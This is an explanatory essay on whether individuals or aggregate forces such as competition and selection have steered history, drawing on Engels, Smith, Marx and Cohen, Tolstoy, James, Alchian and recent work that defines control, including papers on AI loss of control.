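# Have people or impersonal forces steered history?

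## What would it mean for people to have steered history?

Historians, philosophers and social scientists disagree about how far people have directed large changes in their societies, such as the spread of farming, the growth of states, industrialisation and the build-up of modern weapons. Some hold that competition and the needs of production pushed societies into these changes and that hardly anyone chose them. Others answer that leaders, institutions and moral movements have repeatedly changed the course of events. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "steered" to mean quite different things.

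Every social event consists of human actions. A war is people giving orders and other people following them; a financial panic is people selling. Yet many large outcomes match nobody's wishes. Friedrich Engels, in a letter in the *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1890*, explained this with a comparison to mechanics. When several forces push on a body from different sides, it may move in a direction that matches none of them. In the same way, he thought, each person's will runs into everyone else's, and the result is "something that no one willed".

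A person or group steers history when they bring about a large, lasting outcome because they wanted it and acted for it with foresight. In contrast, an aggregate force is a pattern that many people's actions produce together, though none of them aimed for it. Market prices and arms races are standard examples of aggregate forces.

### Three claims and their tests

"People made this happen" can mean that people's actions caused the outcome, that their preferences made a difference to it, or that somebody foresaw and intended it. Writers on both sides shift between these meanings, usually from the weakest to the strongest.

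Human actions cause almost everything that happens in social life, so pointing to them does little to show that people have steered history. People built every nuclear weapon, but it doesn't follow that they chose to live in a world with nuclear weapons, in any sense of "chose" that matters to the argument.

The claim about preferences is stronger. We can test it by imagining that people had wanted something different while the climate, the available technology and the neighbouring societies stayed the same, and asking whether the outcome would have changed. If it would have been much the same whatever people wanted, their preferences made little difference, however active people were.

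Preferences can make a difference, though, and still produce outcomes that people dislike. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024), an essay on the forces that shape history, gives the example of factory farming. Many people like to eat meat, markets respond to what they buy, and the result is a system that many find morally repugnant. The system would not exist if people had not wanted meat, but it is hardly what they would have picked. A separate test of endorsement is therefore needed, which asks whether the people affected would have approved of the outcome if they had seen it in advance.

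The claim that people intended an outcome needs a different kind of evidence, such as plans, speeches or laws that predate the outcome and name it as a goal. Intention alone is not enough for steering, because a person can aim at something that was going to happen anyway, like someone who dances for rain the day before the monsoon. Their effort must also make a difference, so that without it the outcome would not have happened or would have been clearly different. Other people need not endorse the goal, so a conqueror can steer a country toward an outcome that its inhabitants hate.

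### A hope from 1873

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas remark that the modern world, with its nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, does not look close to what they imagine people of the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren. They are guessing at those hopes, but US president Ulysses S. Grant described his own in his *Second Inaugural Address* in March 1873. He argued that commerce, education, the telegraph and steam had changed how much territory governments could hold together, and he believed that God was preparing the world to become one nation with one language, which would need no armies or navies. He also noted that the United States supported a smaller army than any European power of any standing.

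World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). It had risen for eleven years in a row and was the highest the institute has recorded. Grant's United States is now among the three largest spenders, with China and Russia, and SIPRI puts the three together at 51 per cent of the total. The dollar figure exaggerates the contrast with what Grant pictured, because the world economy is vastly larger than it was in 1873. As a share of world output, which is a fairer measure, military spending was 2.5 per cent, while Grant pictured none.

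People trivially caused the armaments. Grant would not have endorsed them, if he meant what he said, and probably few other people in the 1870s would have. Many governments aimed to build particular fleets or missiles, but none aimed at a world that spends $2,887 billion a year on arms. The test of preferences is harder to apply, because it is not obvious that the armies would have disappeared even if everyone since 1873 had wanted peace as much as Grant said he did.

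One politician's speech on a ceremonial occasion is weak evidence of what a generation hoped, and Grant set no date ("in His own good time"), so strictly speaking nobody has shown him wrong. He also said in the same speech that the civilised world was tending towards government by elected representatives, and that hope has fared much better. Even there, he worded it as a forecast of a trend he welcomed. He did adopt some practical aims, including a currency tied to gold and cheap transport routes, but said that no one individual could accomplish them all.

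### Why two states can arm when neither wants an arms race

People who want peace may fail to get it because of a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the simplest case, two rival states each decide whether to arm. The numbers below rank the four possible outcomes for each state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

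| | B stays unarmed | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays unarmed** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A arms** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stays unarmed, A gets 3 by also staying unarmed and 4 by arming, since it can then dominate B. If B arms, A gets 1 by staying unarmed and 2 by arming. So A does better by arming whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so it arms too. Each ends up with 2, although each would have had 3 if both had stayed unarmed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

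The table makes the test of preferences more exact. Both governments already prefer joint disarmament to an arms race, but each still does better by arming, whatever the other does. Suppose they come to care more about peace, so that joint disarmament is worth 3.9 to each of them. Nothing changes, because arming against an unarmed rival still brings 4. If joint disarmament is worth 4.1, staying unarmed becomes the best reply to an unarmed rival, but arming is still the best reply to an armed one, so each state needs a reason to trust the other before it disarms. Preferences can therefore change a great deal without affecting the outcome until a small further change makes them matter, and then only in combination with beliefs about what the other side will do.

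The table simplifies real states by treating each as a single mind that decides once. It also leaves out inspection, bargaining and punishment, which are the usual ways out of the dilemma. Spending totals also don't prove that governments are caught in one. SIPRI connects the recent increases with rearmament and heightened insecurity, and spending rose by 14 per cent in Europe in 2025 while it fell in the United States. That is roughly what one would expect of states reacting to a threat. But a government that wants to conquer its neighbour wants weapons so that it can use them, and in that case somebody did want part of the result.

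*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that the long periods in which deterrence has kept armed rivals from war do not show that states manage their common affairs. It describes mutually assured destruction as a fragile balance that rests on threats, unequal power and fear, and that nobody adopted as a policy for the species. The paper seems right that nobody intended this arrangement. It is less clear that nobody endorses it, since people who would never have designed it may still prefer it to the wars it has prevented.

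### Control as the ability to set goals and reach them

So far "steering" has meant something people did on a particular occasion. A related question is whether they had the capacity to steer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the large literature on humans losing control to artificial intelligence rarely explains what control is. The paper defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably.

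Each condition rules something out. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. The winner of an honest lottery didn't control the result, because buying a ticket isn't a reliable way to win. A goal of travelling faster than light doesn't qualify, because it is unattainable. Chin and colleagues don't quantify "plausibly" or "reliably" and leave both to the context, which makes the definition flexible but borderline cases hard to decide.

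They then set out four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. There must be a working control loop, in which someone or something senses the situation, decides, intervenes, and then senses again. The means of control must have enough range and power to handle whatever conditions arise, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. A heating system that copes with a mild winter but not with a blizzard lacks it. Finally, where the work passes through others who have goals of their own, those goals must fit the larger one well enough. For example, a delivery company can control its deliveries without steering each truck if the drivers' aims, shaped by pay and rules, lead them to arrive on time.

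The last requirement matters most for history, because every large project relies on other people to carry it out. Someone can control a project in this sense without commanding every part of it. The Apollo programme involved up to 400,000 workers at its height, and Chin and colleagues count it as a case in which the United States set itself a goal and reached it.

Humanity as a whole, by contrast, has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop, they write. Its goals emerge as billions of people interact through culture, markets and the competition of ideas. Yet they hold that humanity has "largely" been in the driver's seat through history, and a footnote gives a case that fits all the steps. People detected that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning the ozone layer, and governments agreed to ban them. The bans took effect, and the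 layer has been gradually recovering.

These statements are hard to reconcile. Chin and colleagues allow an observer to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, even when no member ever stated them. That is sensible for a field like mathematics, but applied to all of humanity it risks counting too much as control, since anything people reliably produce between them, including arms races, could then count as their goal. The ozone case avoids this problem because governments stated the goal before they reached it. The problem remains for the claim about the driver's seat, for which Chin and colleagues offer little support beyond the slow spread of religions and a few international agreements.

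A group can agree on one thing without sharing an overall scale of values. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* cites wars and trade disputes as evidence that humanity is not a coherent decision-maker with a single scale of values. That is true, but governments still agreed to ban CFCs while disagreeing about much else.

### Lee's argument that nobody was ever in control

Edward Lee (2021) argues in *Are We Losing Control?* that people cannot be losing control of technology, because they never had it.

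For most of forty years, Lee, an engineer, regarded the software he wrote as his own creation, the result of his deliberate decisions. He came to think that this was like taking personal credit for a bag of groceries when centuries of farming, car-making and commerce had put the food within reach. He argues that existing tools, libraries and programming languages shape a program more than its author's intentions do, and that the culture that receives it largely determines whether it spreads. He calls the belief in top-down design "digital creationism" and sees engineers as closer to a source of mutations in a process of Darwinian evolution.

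Lee relies on selection, in which some practices or organisations spread over others because they survive, grow or are copied more. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy each boat from another boat. A badly made one sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it. After enough rounds of copying the boats are good, and Alain concluded that the sea had fashioned them. No builder needs to understand why a certain hull works, whereas the two armed states may understand their situation perfectly and still be stuck in it.

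The argument is strong evidence against the claim that designers foresee and intend what their technologies become, but much weaker evidence against the claim that preferences make a difference. Alain's builders and fishermen wanted boats that float, and the ones that didn't were lost at sea, so selection produced what people would have endorsed. Whether it does so elsewhere depends on how designs are eliminated. Users do much of the eliminating in social media, and Lee himself says that a quite different design might have emerged if people had been happy to pay for the service. On that account, users' preferences made a large difference to Facebook, even though no user (and perhaps no engineer) aimed at the outcome.

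Lee also asks who "we" are. He finds the idea that 7.8 billion people might collectively control anything absurd, and then considers the engineers of Silicon Valley, the investors and the politicians. It's a fair question, but the ozone agreement counts against his doubts about collective control. It also counts against his further claim that outlawing specific technologies will not be effective, although CFCs may have been unusually easy to give up.

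His conclusion is milder than his slogan, because he accepts that people can still nudge the process with incentives and penalties, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. But someone who can reliably redirect a supertanker controls it, under the definition that Chin and colleagues propose. They make much the same reply to Watson and Brezovec, who hold that an outsider can only disturb a social system and never command it. An outsider who understands how the system responds, and acts in ways that reliably lead to the desired result, does control it, though imperfectly.

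So part of the disagreement is about words. The rest is about how reliably nudges produce the social changes that the people nudging intended. Lee's main evidence that they often don't is privacy law, which he thinks has produced small print and pop-up windows but very little privacy. One field of law is too little evidence for a conclusion about technology in general, let alone about history. But it is the relevant kind of evidence, because it includes a stated aim, an intervention, and a record of what followed.

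### Whose steering, and over how long?

Chin and colleagues observe that whether humans are in control always depends on whose control is meant, and at what level. In the example of the two armed states, each sets out to acquire weapons and does so, which means each is in control of that goal. Together, however, they arrive at an outcome that both rank below one they could have had. The same arms buildup can therefore consistently count as steering by each government and as an aggregate force for the two together.

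The answer also depends on the time span. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest asking which forces would dominate a good explanation of events at a given date. Ten billion years ago the explanation would be physics; ten million years ago, biological evolution; ten thousand years ago, the spread of ideas and practices. Human foresight is a further force, but in their view people use it well only on small and medium scales, such as for buildings or vaccination campaigns. Over longer periods, people understand too little about the effects of their actions. Many also care mainly about the near future, and even those who look further ahead find it hard to coordinate.

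Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call these barriers a matter of degree, not of kind. They list deliberate attempts at something bigger, including the abolition of slavery, transcontinental railways, communism and the United Nations. Some had significant success, but all of them, they say, had important consequences over the following decades that nobody expected. Historians can therefore read the same evidence correctly and find a good deal of steering if they ask whether the builders of a railway got their railway, but much less if they ask whether anyone chose the society that grew up around it.

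Deliberate choices can also become conditions that later people did not choose. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas put laws, political institutions and corporations in this class, because people made them deliberately but their successors cannot easily change them. Grant had run into one such institution before he gave his speech. In his first term he wanted the United States to annex Santo Domingo, now the Dominican Republic, but the Senate rejected the treaty. Grant as an individual, though the most powerful man in the country, failed to bring about a large change he wanted, while the United States, taken as a single actor, considered annexation by its own procedure and declined. The senators could stop him because the framers of the constitution had deliberately given the Senate a say over treaties more than eighty years earlier.

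## How did earlier thinkers argue for impersonal forces in history?

In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson argued that few governments begin as deliberate designs like the one the framers of the US Constitution would draw up twenty years later. He thought that people try to remove an inconvenience or gain some immediate advantage, and so arrive at arrangements they could not have foreseen. In his view, nations stumble on their institutions, which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design".

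Ancient writers credited Lycurgus with the constitution of Sparta and Romulus with that of Rome. Ferguson thought it more likely that both grew out of the circumstances and character of the people, and that later generations, who could see what the institutions achieved, assumed somebody must have planned them. He also borrowed Oliver Cromwell's remark that a man never climbs higher than when he doesn't know where he is going, and thought it truer still of communities. He took the remark from the memoirs of Cardinal de Retz, a French politician who spent much of his career plotting. *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* notes that the citation may seem paradoxical at this point in the argument.

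The American constitution is an awkward case for Ferguson. Its framers argued over the clauses, wrote down many of their reasons and got a government that worked more or less as written. A defender of Ferguson could answer that they took much of the design from colonial charters and English practice, and that they didn't plan for the political parties that soon ran the government. Ferguson himself claimed only that people seldom follow any one person's plan. His argument concerns intention and doesn't imply that preferences make no difference, since people with different wants would have removed different inconveniences.

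### Smith on merchants and barons

Adam Smith's "invisible hand" is the best-known version of Ferguson's idea, though Smith used the phrase only once in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in an argument against restrictions on imports. He reasoned that a merchant prefers to invest at home, where he can watch his money, and picks whatever trade gives the most valuable product. When every merchant does this, the country's output becomes about as large as it can be, although each thinks only of his own profit.

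Smith's account of how the feudal lords lost their power is more useful here because it explains a change from one kind of society to another. A great lord with no foreign goods to buy could do little with the produce of his land except feed people, so he kept a crowd of retainers and tenants who depended on him and fought for him. Then merchants began to offer him things he could consume alone, such as diamond buckles, and he dismissed his retainers to pay for them. He also wanted higher rents, which tenants would accept only in return for long leases. A tenant with a long lease no longer had to obey him. In time the lords could no longer obstruct the king's courts. Smith stressed that neither the lords, who wanted trinkets, nor the merchants, who wanted profit, foresaw or intended the revolution they brought about.

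Similar trade had a very different effect in Poland. From the sixteenth century Polish lords sold grain to western Europe and bought western luxuries, but they bound their peasants more tightly to the estates, in what historians call the second serfdom. So Smith's mechanism must have depended on something he took for granted, perhaps the strength of western kings and towns, or the peasants' ability to resist.

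Self-interest does not reliably serve the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) gives an example from the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster. When demand falls, every employer cuts wages to protect profits. This could work for one employer acting alone, but when all of them do it, workers have less to spend and profits fall further. As with the invisible hand, people pursuing their own interests produce a result they did not intend, but here the result is harmful.

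G. W. F. Hegel, who lectured on the philosophy of history in Berlin in the 1820s, agreed that people rarely intend the large results of what they do, but thought those results had a direction. He saw history as the progress of the consciousness of freedom. Caesar fought to save his own position from his rivals, and by winning he also replaced a republic that Hegel considered already hollow. Hegel called this the cunning of reason, because reason reaches its ends through the passions of individuals, who suffer in the process. But he identified those ends by looking at what had happened. Smith can explain step by step why a lord who buys diamond buckles ends up with fewer soldiers. Hegel offers no comparable steps from Caesar's ambition to the growth of freedom, and he could have described almost any outcome as reason's work. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels complained in *The Holy Family* (1845)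 that history does nothing and fights no battles, since only living people act and fight.

### Marx's Preface and Cohen's reconstruction

Marx had studied law and philosophy, and as a young newspaper editor in the Rhineland he was embarrassed to have to write about thefts of wood and the condition of the Moselle peasants. In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), he recalls that he then went back to Hegel's philosophy of law and concluded that laws and forms of government originate in the material conditions of life.

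Marx sets out his general theory in about a page. When people produce what they live on, they enter into relations with one another that are "independent of their will". These relations of production make up the economic structure of a society. Its laws and politics, which Marx calls the superstructure, rest on that structure. The relations suit a particular stage in the growth of the productive forces, and at first they help the forces to grow. Later they hold that growth back, and a period of social revolution begins. No social order disappears until it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. Marx adds that mankind only sets itself tasks it can solve, because a problem arises only when the means of solving it exist or are at least forming.

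Sayer (1987) points out in *The Violence of Abstraction* that the Preface leaves most of its key terms undefined or defines them through one another. The philosopher G. A. Cohen supplied definitions in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). The book began analytical Marxism, a movement that restated Marx with the methods of mainstream philosophy and economics. For Cohen, the productive forces are the means of production (tools, raw materials, premises) and labour power (strength, skill, technical knowledge). The relations of production are the powers that people have, or lack, over those forces. For example, a slave owner has power over both the tools and the worker, while a capitalist owns the tools but has to hire the worker.

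Cohen's development thesis is that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. They grow when a society needs less labour to meet the basic physical needs of its producers. Cohen derives the thesis from the premises that people live with scarcity, are at least somewhat rational, and are intelligent enough to improve their circumstances. So they look for ways to get more from their work, and they don't normally give up the ones they find.

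His primacy thesis is that the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production far more than the relations explain the forces. But Marx also thought that the relations help or hinder the growth of the forces, which looks like an explanation in the opposite direction.

Cohen reconciles the two through functional explanation, which accounts for something by its effects, as when one says that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Since an effect comes after its cause, Cohen explains the bones by a fact that already held beforehand, namely that hollow bones would help such an animal fly. In the same way, a society has certain relations of production because, at its level of technology, those relations would help production grow. The relations therefore exist because of their influence on the forces.

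As an example, Cohen remarked that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computer technology (quoted in Levine and Wright, 1980, *Rationality and Class Struggle*). According to the development thesis, a slave society that works with hand tools would improve its technology over the generations until it could build computers. The people who build and run computers need a good deal of education, and Cohen thought that workers with that much education would revolt and win.

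Cohen saw that this incompatibility doesn't by itself establish the primacy thesis, because the owners might keep their slaves ignorant and do without computers. (Several states in the American South did make it a crime to teach enslaved people to read.) He argues, again from the development thesis, that in the long run people will not go without a technology that would spare them so much work, so slavery has to end. Functional explanation then accounts for what replaces it. If wage labour is the arrangement under which this society can best use and improve its computers, wage labour will spread for that reason.

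Cohen applied the same reasoning to all of history. He divided it into four stages according to the surplus, which is what a society produces beyond its producers' needs.

| Surplus | Form of society | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Classless | No group can live off the work of another |
| Some | Class society before capitalism | Producers would not willingly give up consumption for investment, so an exploiting class must take the surplus |
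| Moderately high | Capitalism | There is enough for regular investment in new technology, and the market compels people to make it |
| Massive | Classless again | Growth no longer requires such sacrifices, so producers can control the surplus themselves |

People are active at every stage of Cohen's theory, but it requires only that nearly all of them want less toil. If they do, their religions, loyalties and political hopes can vary a great deal without changing the order of the stages.

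### Elster's demand for a mechanism

Elster thought that Marx did rely on functional explanation and that this was a mistake. He held that explaining something in society means showing the desires and beliefs that produce it. Biologists can explain birds' light bones by their effects because birds with lighter bones fly better and leave more offspring, so natural selection spreads lighter bones. It is unclear what similar process would link wage labour to its effects. In Cohen's example, the revolt explains how slavery falls but not why wage labour follows, since the victors might have set up small farms or become masters themselves.

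Elster accepted part of Marx's work. Warren (1995), in *Marx and methodological individualism*, quotes Elster's view that Marx took the old insight that people's actions can have results no one designed and turned it into a scientific method. Elster meant the passages where Marx traces an unintended result to what particular people did in particular situations, and he recommended game theory for doing more of this.

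Cohen replied that an explanation can be good before anyone has filled in the details. Nineteenth-century Darwinians already had an excellent explanation of hollow bones, and genetics later improved it. Marx's theory might be at the stage Darwinism was at before genetics. Cohen also thought that game theory would explain the wrong thing, because it might show who wins a particular political struggle, but whether the victory lasts depends on material conditions.

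The comparison with Darwin helps Cohen less than he hoped. Darwin had a mechanism, selection, and lacked only a sound account of inheritance. Marx's theory lacks an equivalent of selection, for which the usual candidate is competition between firms and between states. Cohen is right that we can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects without knowing the mechanism. But then the evidence has to come from the historical pattern, which is patchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the "long period" in Chinese history and the second serfdom in Poland as casting doubt on the claim that productive forces seldom regress. It also reports that some historians, including Robert Brenner, doubt whether people in pre-capitalist societies had any incentive to transform property relations as the theory requires.

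Elster's standard may be too strict in another way. Andrew Levine and Erik Olin Wright, in later work with the philosopher Elliott Sober, argued that some social facts can each arise from many different sets of facts about individuals. One firm survives because its labour is cheap, another because it holds a patent. The general fact that unprofitable firms disappear can still explain what an industry looks like, and a list of every manager's decisions might add little. If so, an impersonal explanation can be a real explanation even though only individuals act.

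Levine and Wright accept functional explanation in principle, but their main complaint against Cohen is that people may have a strong interest in changing their society and still lack the power to do it. That power depends on what Levine and Wright call class capacities, the organisational, ideological and material resources that a class has for struggle. Cohen believed that a class able to make production thrive would attract allies and gain confidence, so classes with an interest in change would tend to gain the capacity for it. Levine and Wright answer that divided labour markets, racial and ethnic divisions, the legal system and advertising can all keep workers disorganised, however much they stand to gain. These obstacles come largely from the relations of production, so the causal influence of those relations, which Cohen wanted to treat as secondary, determines whether a revolution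 happens.

This seems to me the more damaging objection

 of the two, because a mechanism may yet turn up, while a common interest that nobody can act on is simply the collective action problem again. It gets worse when the fetters are light. According to *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Cohen did not require production to stagnate completely before relations counted as fetters. That makes the claim that class societies eventually fetter production easier to believe, but people are less likely to risk a revolution over growth that is merely slower than it could be.

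Cohen predicted in 1978 that premature attempts at socialist revolution, whatever their immediate outcome, would end in a return to capitalism. Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) reports that he regarded the Soviet collapse as confirming Marx's theory. His prediction came true in Russia, but he had set no date, and many opponents of Marxism had expected the Soviet economy to fail for other reasons, such as the planners' lack of real prices. The Soviet Union also industrialised rapidly without capitalists, which is hard to explain using Cohen's table.

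He later narrowed what the theory had to explain. For Protestantism, it has to explain only the features that affected the economy, and show that they arose because they would have such effects. It does not have to explain why Protestantism took hold or how it changed religious life.

### Tolstoy on what a command can do

Leo Tolstoy came to his doubts about great men by asking what happens when a commander gives an order. In the second epilogue of *War and Peace* (1869), he observed that historians had stopped explaining events by the will of God and now explained them by "power", without saying what power was. Some supposed that a people transfers its collective will to its ruler. Tolstoy allowed that this theory might be useful to lawyers, but thought it did not help explain revolutions, conquests and civil wars.

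Tolstoy argued that only God could issue a single command that covered years of events. A person acts in time, and each order depends on earlier ones. On this view, Napoleon never ordered the invasion of Russia. He had papers sent to Vienna one day and gave instructions about supplies the next. Historians later grouped thousands of small events and treated the orders that happened to fit them as one great order.

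Tolstoy thought commands seem to cause events because people forget the orders that came to nothing. Napoleon spent years preparing to invade England and never tried it, then invaded Russia, a country he had wanted as an ally. Tolstoy compares this to men hauling a log. Each says how and where to haul it, the log goes roughly where one of them said, and afterwards he seems to have given the order.

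Tolstoy modeled all collective action on an army, which is shaped like a cone, with many soldiers at the base and one commander at the top. In the *Second Epilogue* of *War and Peace*, he states as a law that the more directly people take part in an action, the less they command and the more of them there are. Near the start of his account of 1812, he had already concluded that a French corporal's willingness to serve was as much a cause of the war as Napoleon's refusal to withdraw his troops, because there would have been no war if that corporal and a thousand other corporals and soldiers had refused to serve.

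Tolstoy shows that Napoleon's invasion of Russia needed both him and his corporals, but it doesn't follow that they made the same difference. Napoleon could have called off the invasion by himself. A thousand corporals could have stopped it only by refusing together, and each would have risked a firing squad without knowing whether the others would join him.

His point about forgotten orders is good, and it applies to any history written from the winners' archives. It shows that historians overrate commanders. To prove that commands do nothing, he would have to show that soldiers carry out orders no more often than they follow a passing suggestion, which is plainly false of Napoleon's army. The plan to invade England failed because the Royal Navy held the Channel. Napoleon could choose only among things his forces were able to do, which included marching on Moscow.

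### Carlyle's heroes and James's variations

Thomas Carlyle had defended nearly the opposite view in *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History* (1841), where he wrote that world history is at bottom the history of great men. Critics of his day held that an age produces the great man it needs. Carlyle answered that ages had often needed a great man and gone to ruin because none appeared. He compared such an age to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that would ignite it.

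Carlyle's argument is better than his reputation suggests, since it shows that a need for a leader isn't enough to produce one. But he recognised his heroes by their success, a habit Tolstoy complained of. The philosopher Herbert Spencer added in the 1870s that a society must make the great man before he can remake it. The great man gets his language, knowledge and followers from the people around him.

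William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, answered Spencer in an 1880 lecture that he later reprinted as "Great Men and Their Environment". He credited Darwin with separating two questions that earlier naturalists had confused: what causes a variation to appear, and what causes it to survive. The environment explains only why it survives. James thought that unusual people, likewise, are born for physiological reasons that no study of society could reveal, and that their society then adopts or rejects them. If it adopts them, they change it, much as a new species changes the balance of life in a region.

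William James mocked the idea that social pressures made Shakespeare's birth in Stratford in 1564 inevitable, and that if the child had died, another mother would have borne a duplicate. He also asked whether Britain would have had its imperial ideal if Robert Clive, who later conquered Bengal, had died when he tried to shoot himself as a young man in Madras. But James accepted that the environment also matters, since a genius can come too early or too late to have much influence.

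James's comparison can also be used against him. When useful variations are common and selection is severe, it matters little which one appears first. Breton fishermen would have ended up with seaworthy boats whichever builder hit on the right hull. Engels argued similarly in 1894 that without Napoleon, someone else would have filled his place. An individual matters most when few others could have done the same thing, or when circumstances allowed several quite different outcomes. Hardly anyone else could have written Shakespeare's plays. Clive is a harder case, because the East India Company had other ambitious officers and the French had similar plans. We can't tell from anecdotes how often leaders are replaceable, but researchers have since found statistical ways to test it.

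### Berlin on blame

Isaiah Berlin objected to impersonal forces for a different reason in "Historical Inevitability", a 1953 lecture. When we blame someone, we assume that he could have acted otherwise. If large forces determine what people do, nobody could have, and blaming a tyrant makes no more sense than blaming an avalanche. A historian who believes in such forces should therefore stop praising and blaming altogether, but Berlin noticed that hardly any do. He thought that taking determinism seriously would change our language and way of thinking more than its defenders realised, though he didn't claim to have refuted it. He also suspected that many people liked the doctrine because it offered them an excuse. The Preface gives some support for this, since Marx writes that the antagonism in capitalist production comes from people's social conditions and is not an antagonism between individuals.

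The historian E. H. Carr argued in *What Is History?* (1961) that every day we look for the causes of people's behavior and still hold them responsible for it. If a normally friendly acquaintance is suddenly rude, we look for a cause, perhaps trouble at home, and still think he should not have been rude.

Most of these theories don't say that anyone's actions were unavoidable, either. Cohen's theory implies that slavery will eventually give way to something more productive, but not that a particular owner had to whip a particular slave. Someone can believe that a European war was almost certain by 1914 and also that an officer who shot his prisoners could have spared them. Berlin's argument does apply to Tolstoy, who ended his epilogue by denying that our sense of freedom is accurate.

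People can share the blame for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner they know to be innocent, and any two of the bullets would have killed him, no soldier could have saved him by refusing to fire, yet all ten are to blame. In *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, Moynihan (2026) describes the ordinary idea of guilt as requiring that the culprit could have acted otherwise and that the harm would not have occurred if he had. The second requirement is too strict. Circumstances do sometimes excuse people, but for a different reason. A government that arms because its neighbour has armed is less to blame than one that arms for conquest, since disarming alone would have put its own citizens in danger.

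## How can competition produce outcomes that nobody chose?

Cohen's theory of history lacks an equivalent of natural selection, but economists already had one for firms when he wrote. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, describes the earlier dispute over how firms set prices. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen ignored the textbook rule for setting prices and used a rule of thumb based on their full costs. This was hard to reconcile with the theory that firms calculate how to maximize profit. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could predict what an industry would look like without assuming that anyone in it calculated correctly.

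A firm that makes a profit, whether through skill or luck, stays in business, and one that keeps losing money disappears. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be a day later, even though the drivers didn't know when they chose.

Firms do things differently because they guess differently about an uncertain future. Those whose practices bring in more money survive and grow, and other firms copy whatever they think made them successful. After enough rounds, most of the industry follows the more profitable practice, and perhaps nobody in it can say why it works. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Much of the innovation is accidental, because people who try to copy a successful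 rival get some detail wrong and occasionally do better as a result.

Suppose wages rise and no employer changes the size of his workforce in response. Firms that already happened to use fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average number of workers per machine falls across the industry, even though no employer replaced workers with machines.

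Somebody may still have arranged the conditions under which firms compete. A government might raise the minimum wage because it wants industry to mechanise, using selection to steer much as a farmer does when he breeds from his woolliest sheep. Alchian's argument shows only that selection doesn't require anyone to do this.

### Why the survivors need not be the best

Many economists thought selection justified treating firms as if they maximised profits. Manne and Zywicki (2014) read Alchian roughly this way in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, and write that markets "adopt" the firms that best fit their environments.

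The economist Sidney Winter had attacked that inference in "Economic 'Natural Selection' and the Theory of the Firm" (1964). For selection to spread a good practice, the profitable firm has to expand, but its owner may spend the profit on something else. The profit also has to come from a habit that the firm keeps. If it came from a lucky guess, the firm's growth spreads nothing useful. Perhaps Winter's most important point is that competition tests habits only in the conditions that occur. An airline whose routines suit cheap fuel can flourish for thirty years and collapse when the price of fuel triples. Concluding from those thirty years that airlines respond well to prices would have been a serious mistake.

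Alchian claimed less than his followers did. He argued that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". He compared a firm that improves by small steps to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of its own rock, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound.

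Even a firm that survives for a long time may owe its survival to luck rather than quality. Alchian used an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. Someone who saw only those remaining pairs might mistake their luck for skill.

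An outcome that nobody chose was not necessarily bound to happen, though people often confuse the two claims. If competition removes only arrangements that are clearly worse than others people have tried, several quite different ones may survive, and which one becomes common can depend on who tried what first.

### Customs that spread with the groups that hold them

From the 1980s the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson extended this reasoning to tribes, religions and states. They had to deal with a problem that hardly arises for Alchian, which is that a custom can help a group but hurt the members who follow it. A clan whose men all fight will probably beat a clan whose men run away, but a man who hides during the battle keeps his life and his share of the land. If people copy whoever does best, they will copy him, and the custom of fighting will die out within the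 clan before it can help the clan win many wars.

Genetic differences between groups are usually too small to overcome this difficulty, because people move and marry between groups. Boyd and Richerson argued that culture can keep groups different. Newcomers tend to copy the local majority, and groups punish people who break the rules and sometimes those who fail to punish rule-breakers. Once everyone expects to be punished for hiding from a fight, fighting is in each person's own interest. Punishment can sustain almost any custom, including useless and cruel ones, so neighbouring groups can settle into very different but stable ways of life. Competition then spreads a custom when groups that have it take over the land of others, when other groups copy it, or when people leave worse-run groups and adopt the ways of the group they join.

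Competition can produce outcomes nobody chose without bloodshed. British firms made the first synthetic dyes in the 1850s. German firms later hired university-trained chemists and gave them laboratories, and by 1900 they dominated the world market. British and American companies eventually set up research laboratories too. The German manufacturers had planned ahead, even lobbying their governments to pay for chemistry professors, but they did so to sell dye, not to make the research laboratory a normal part of large companies all over the world.

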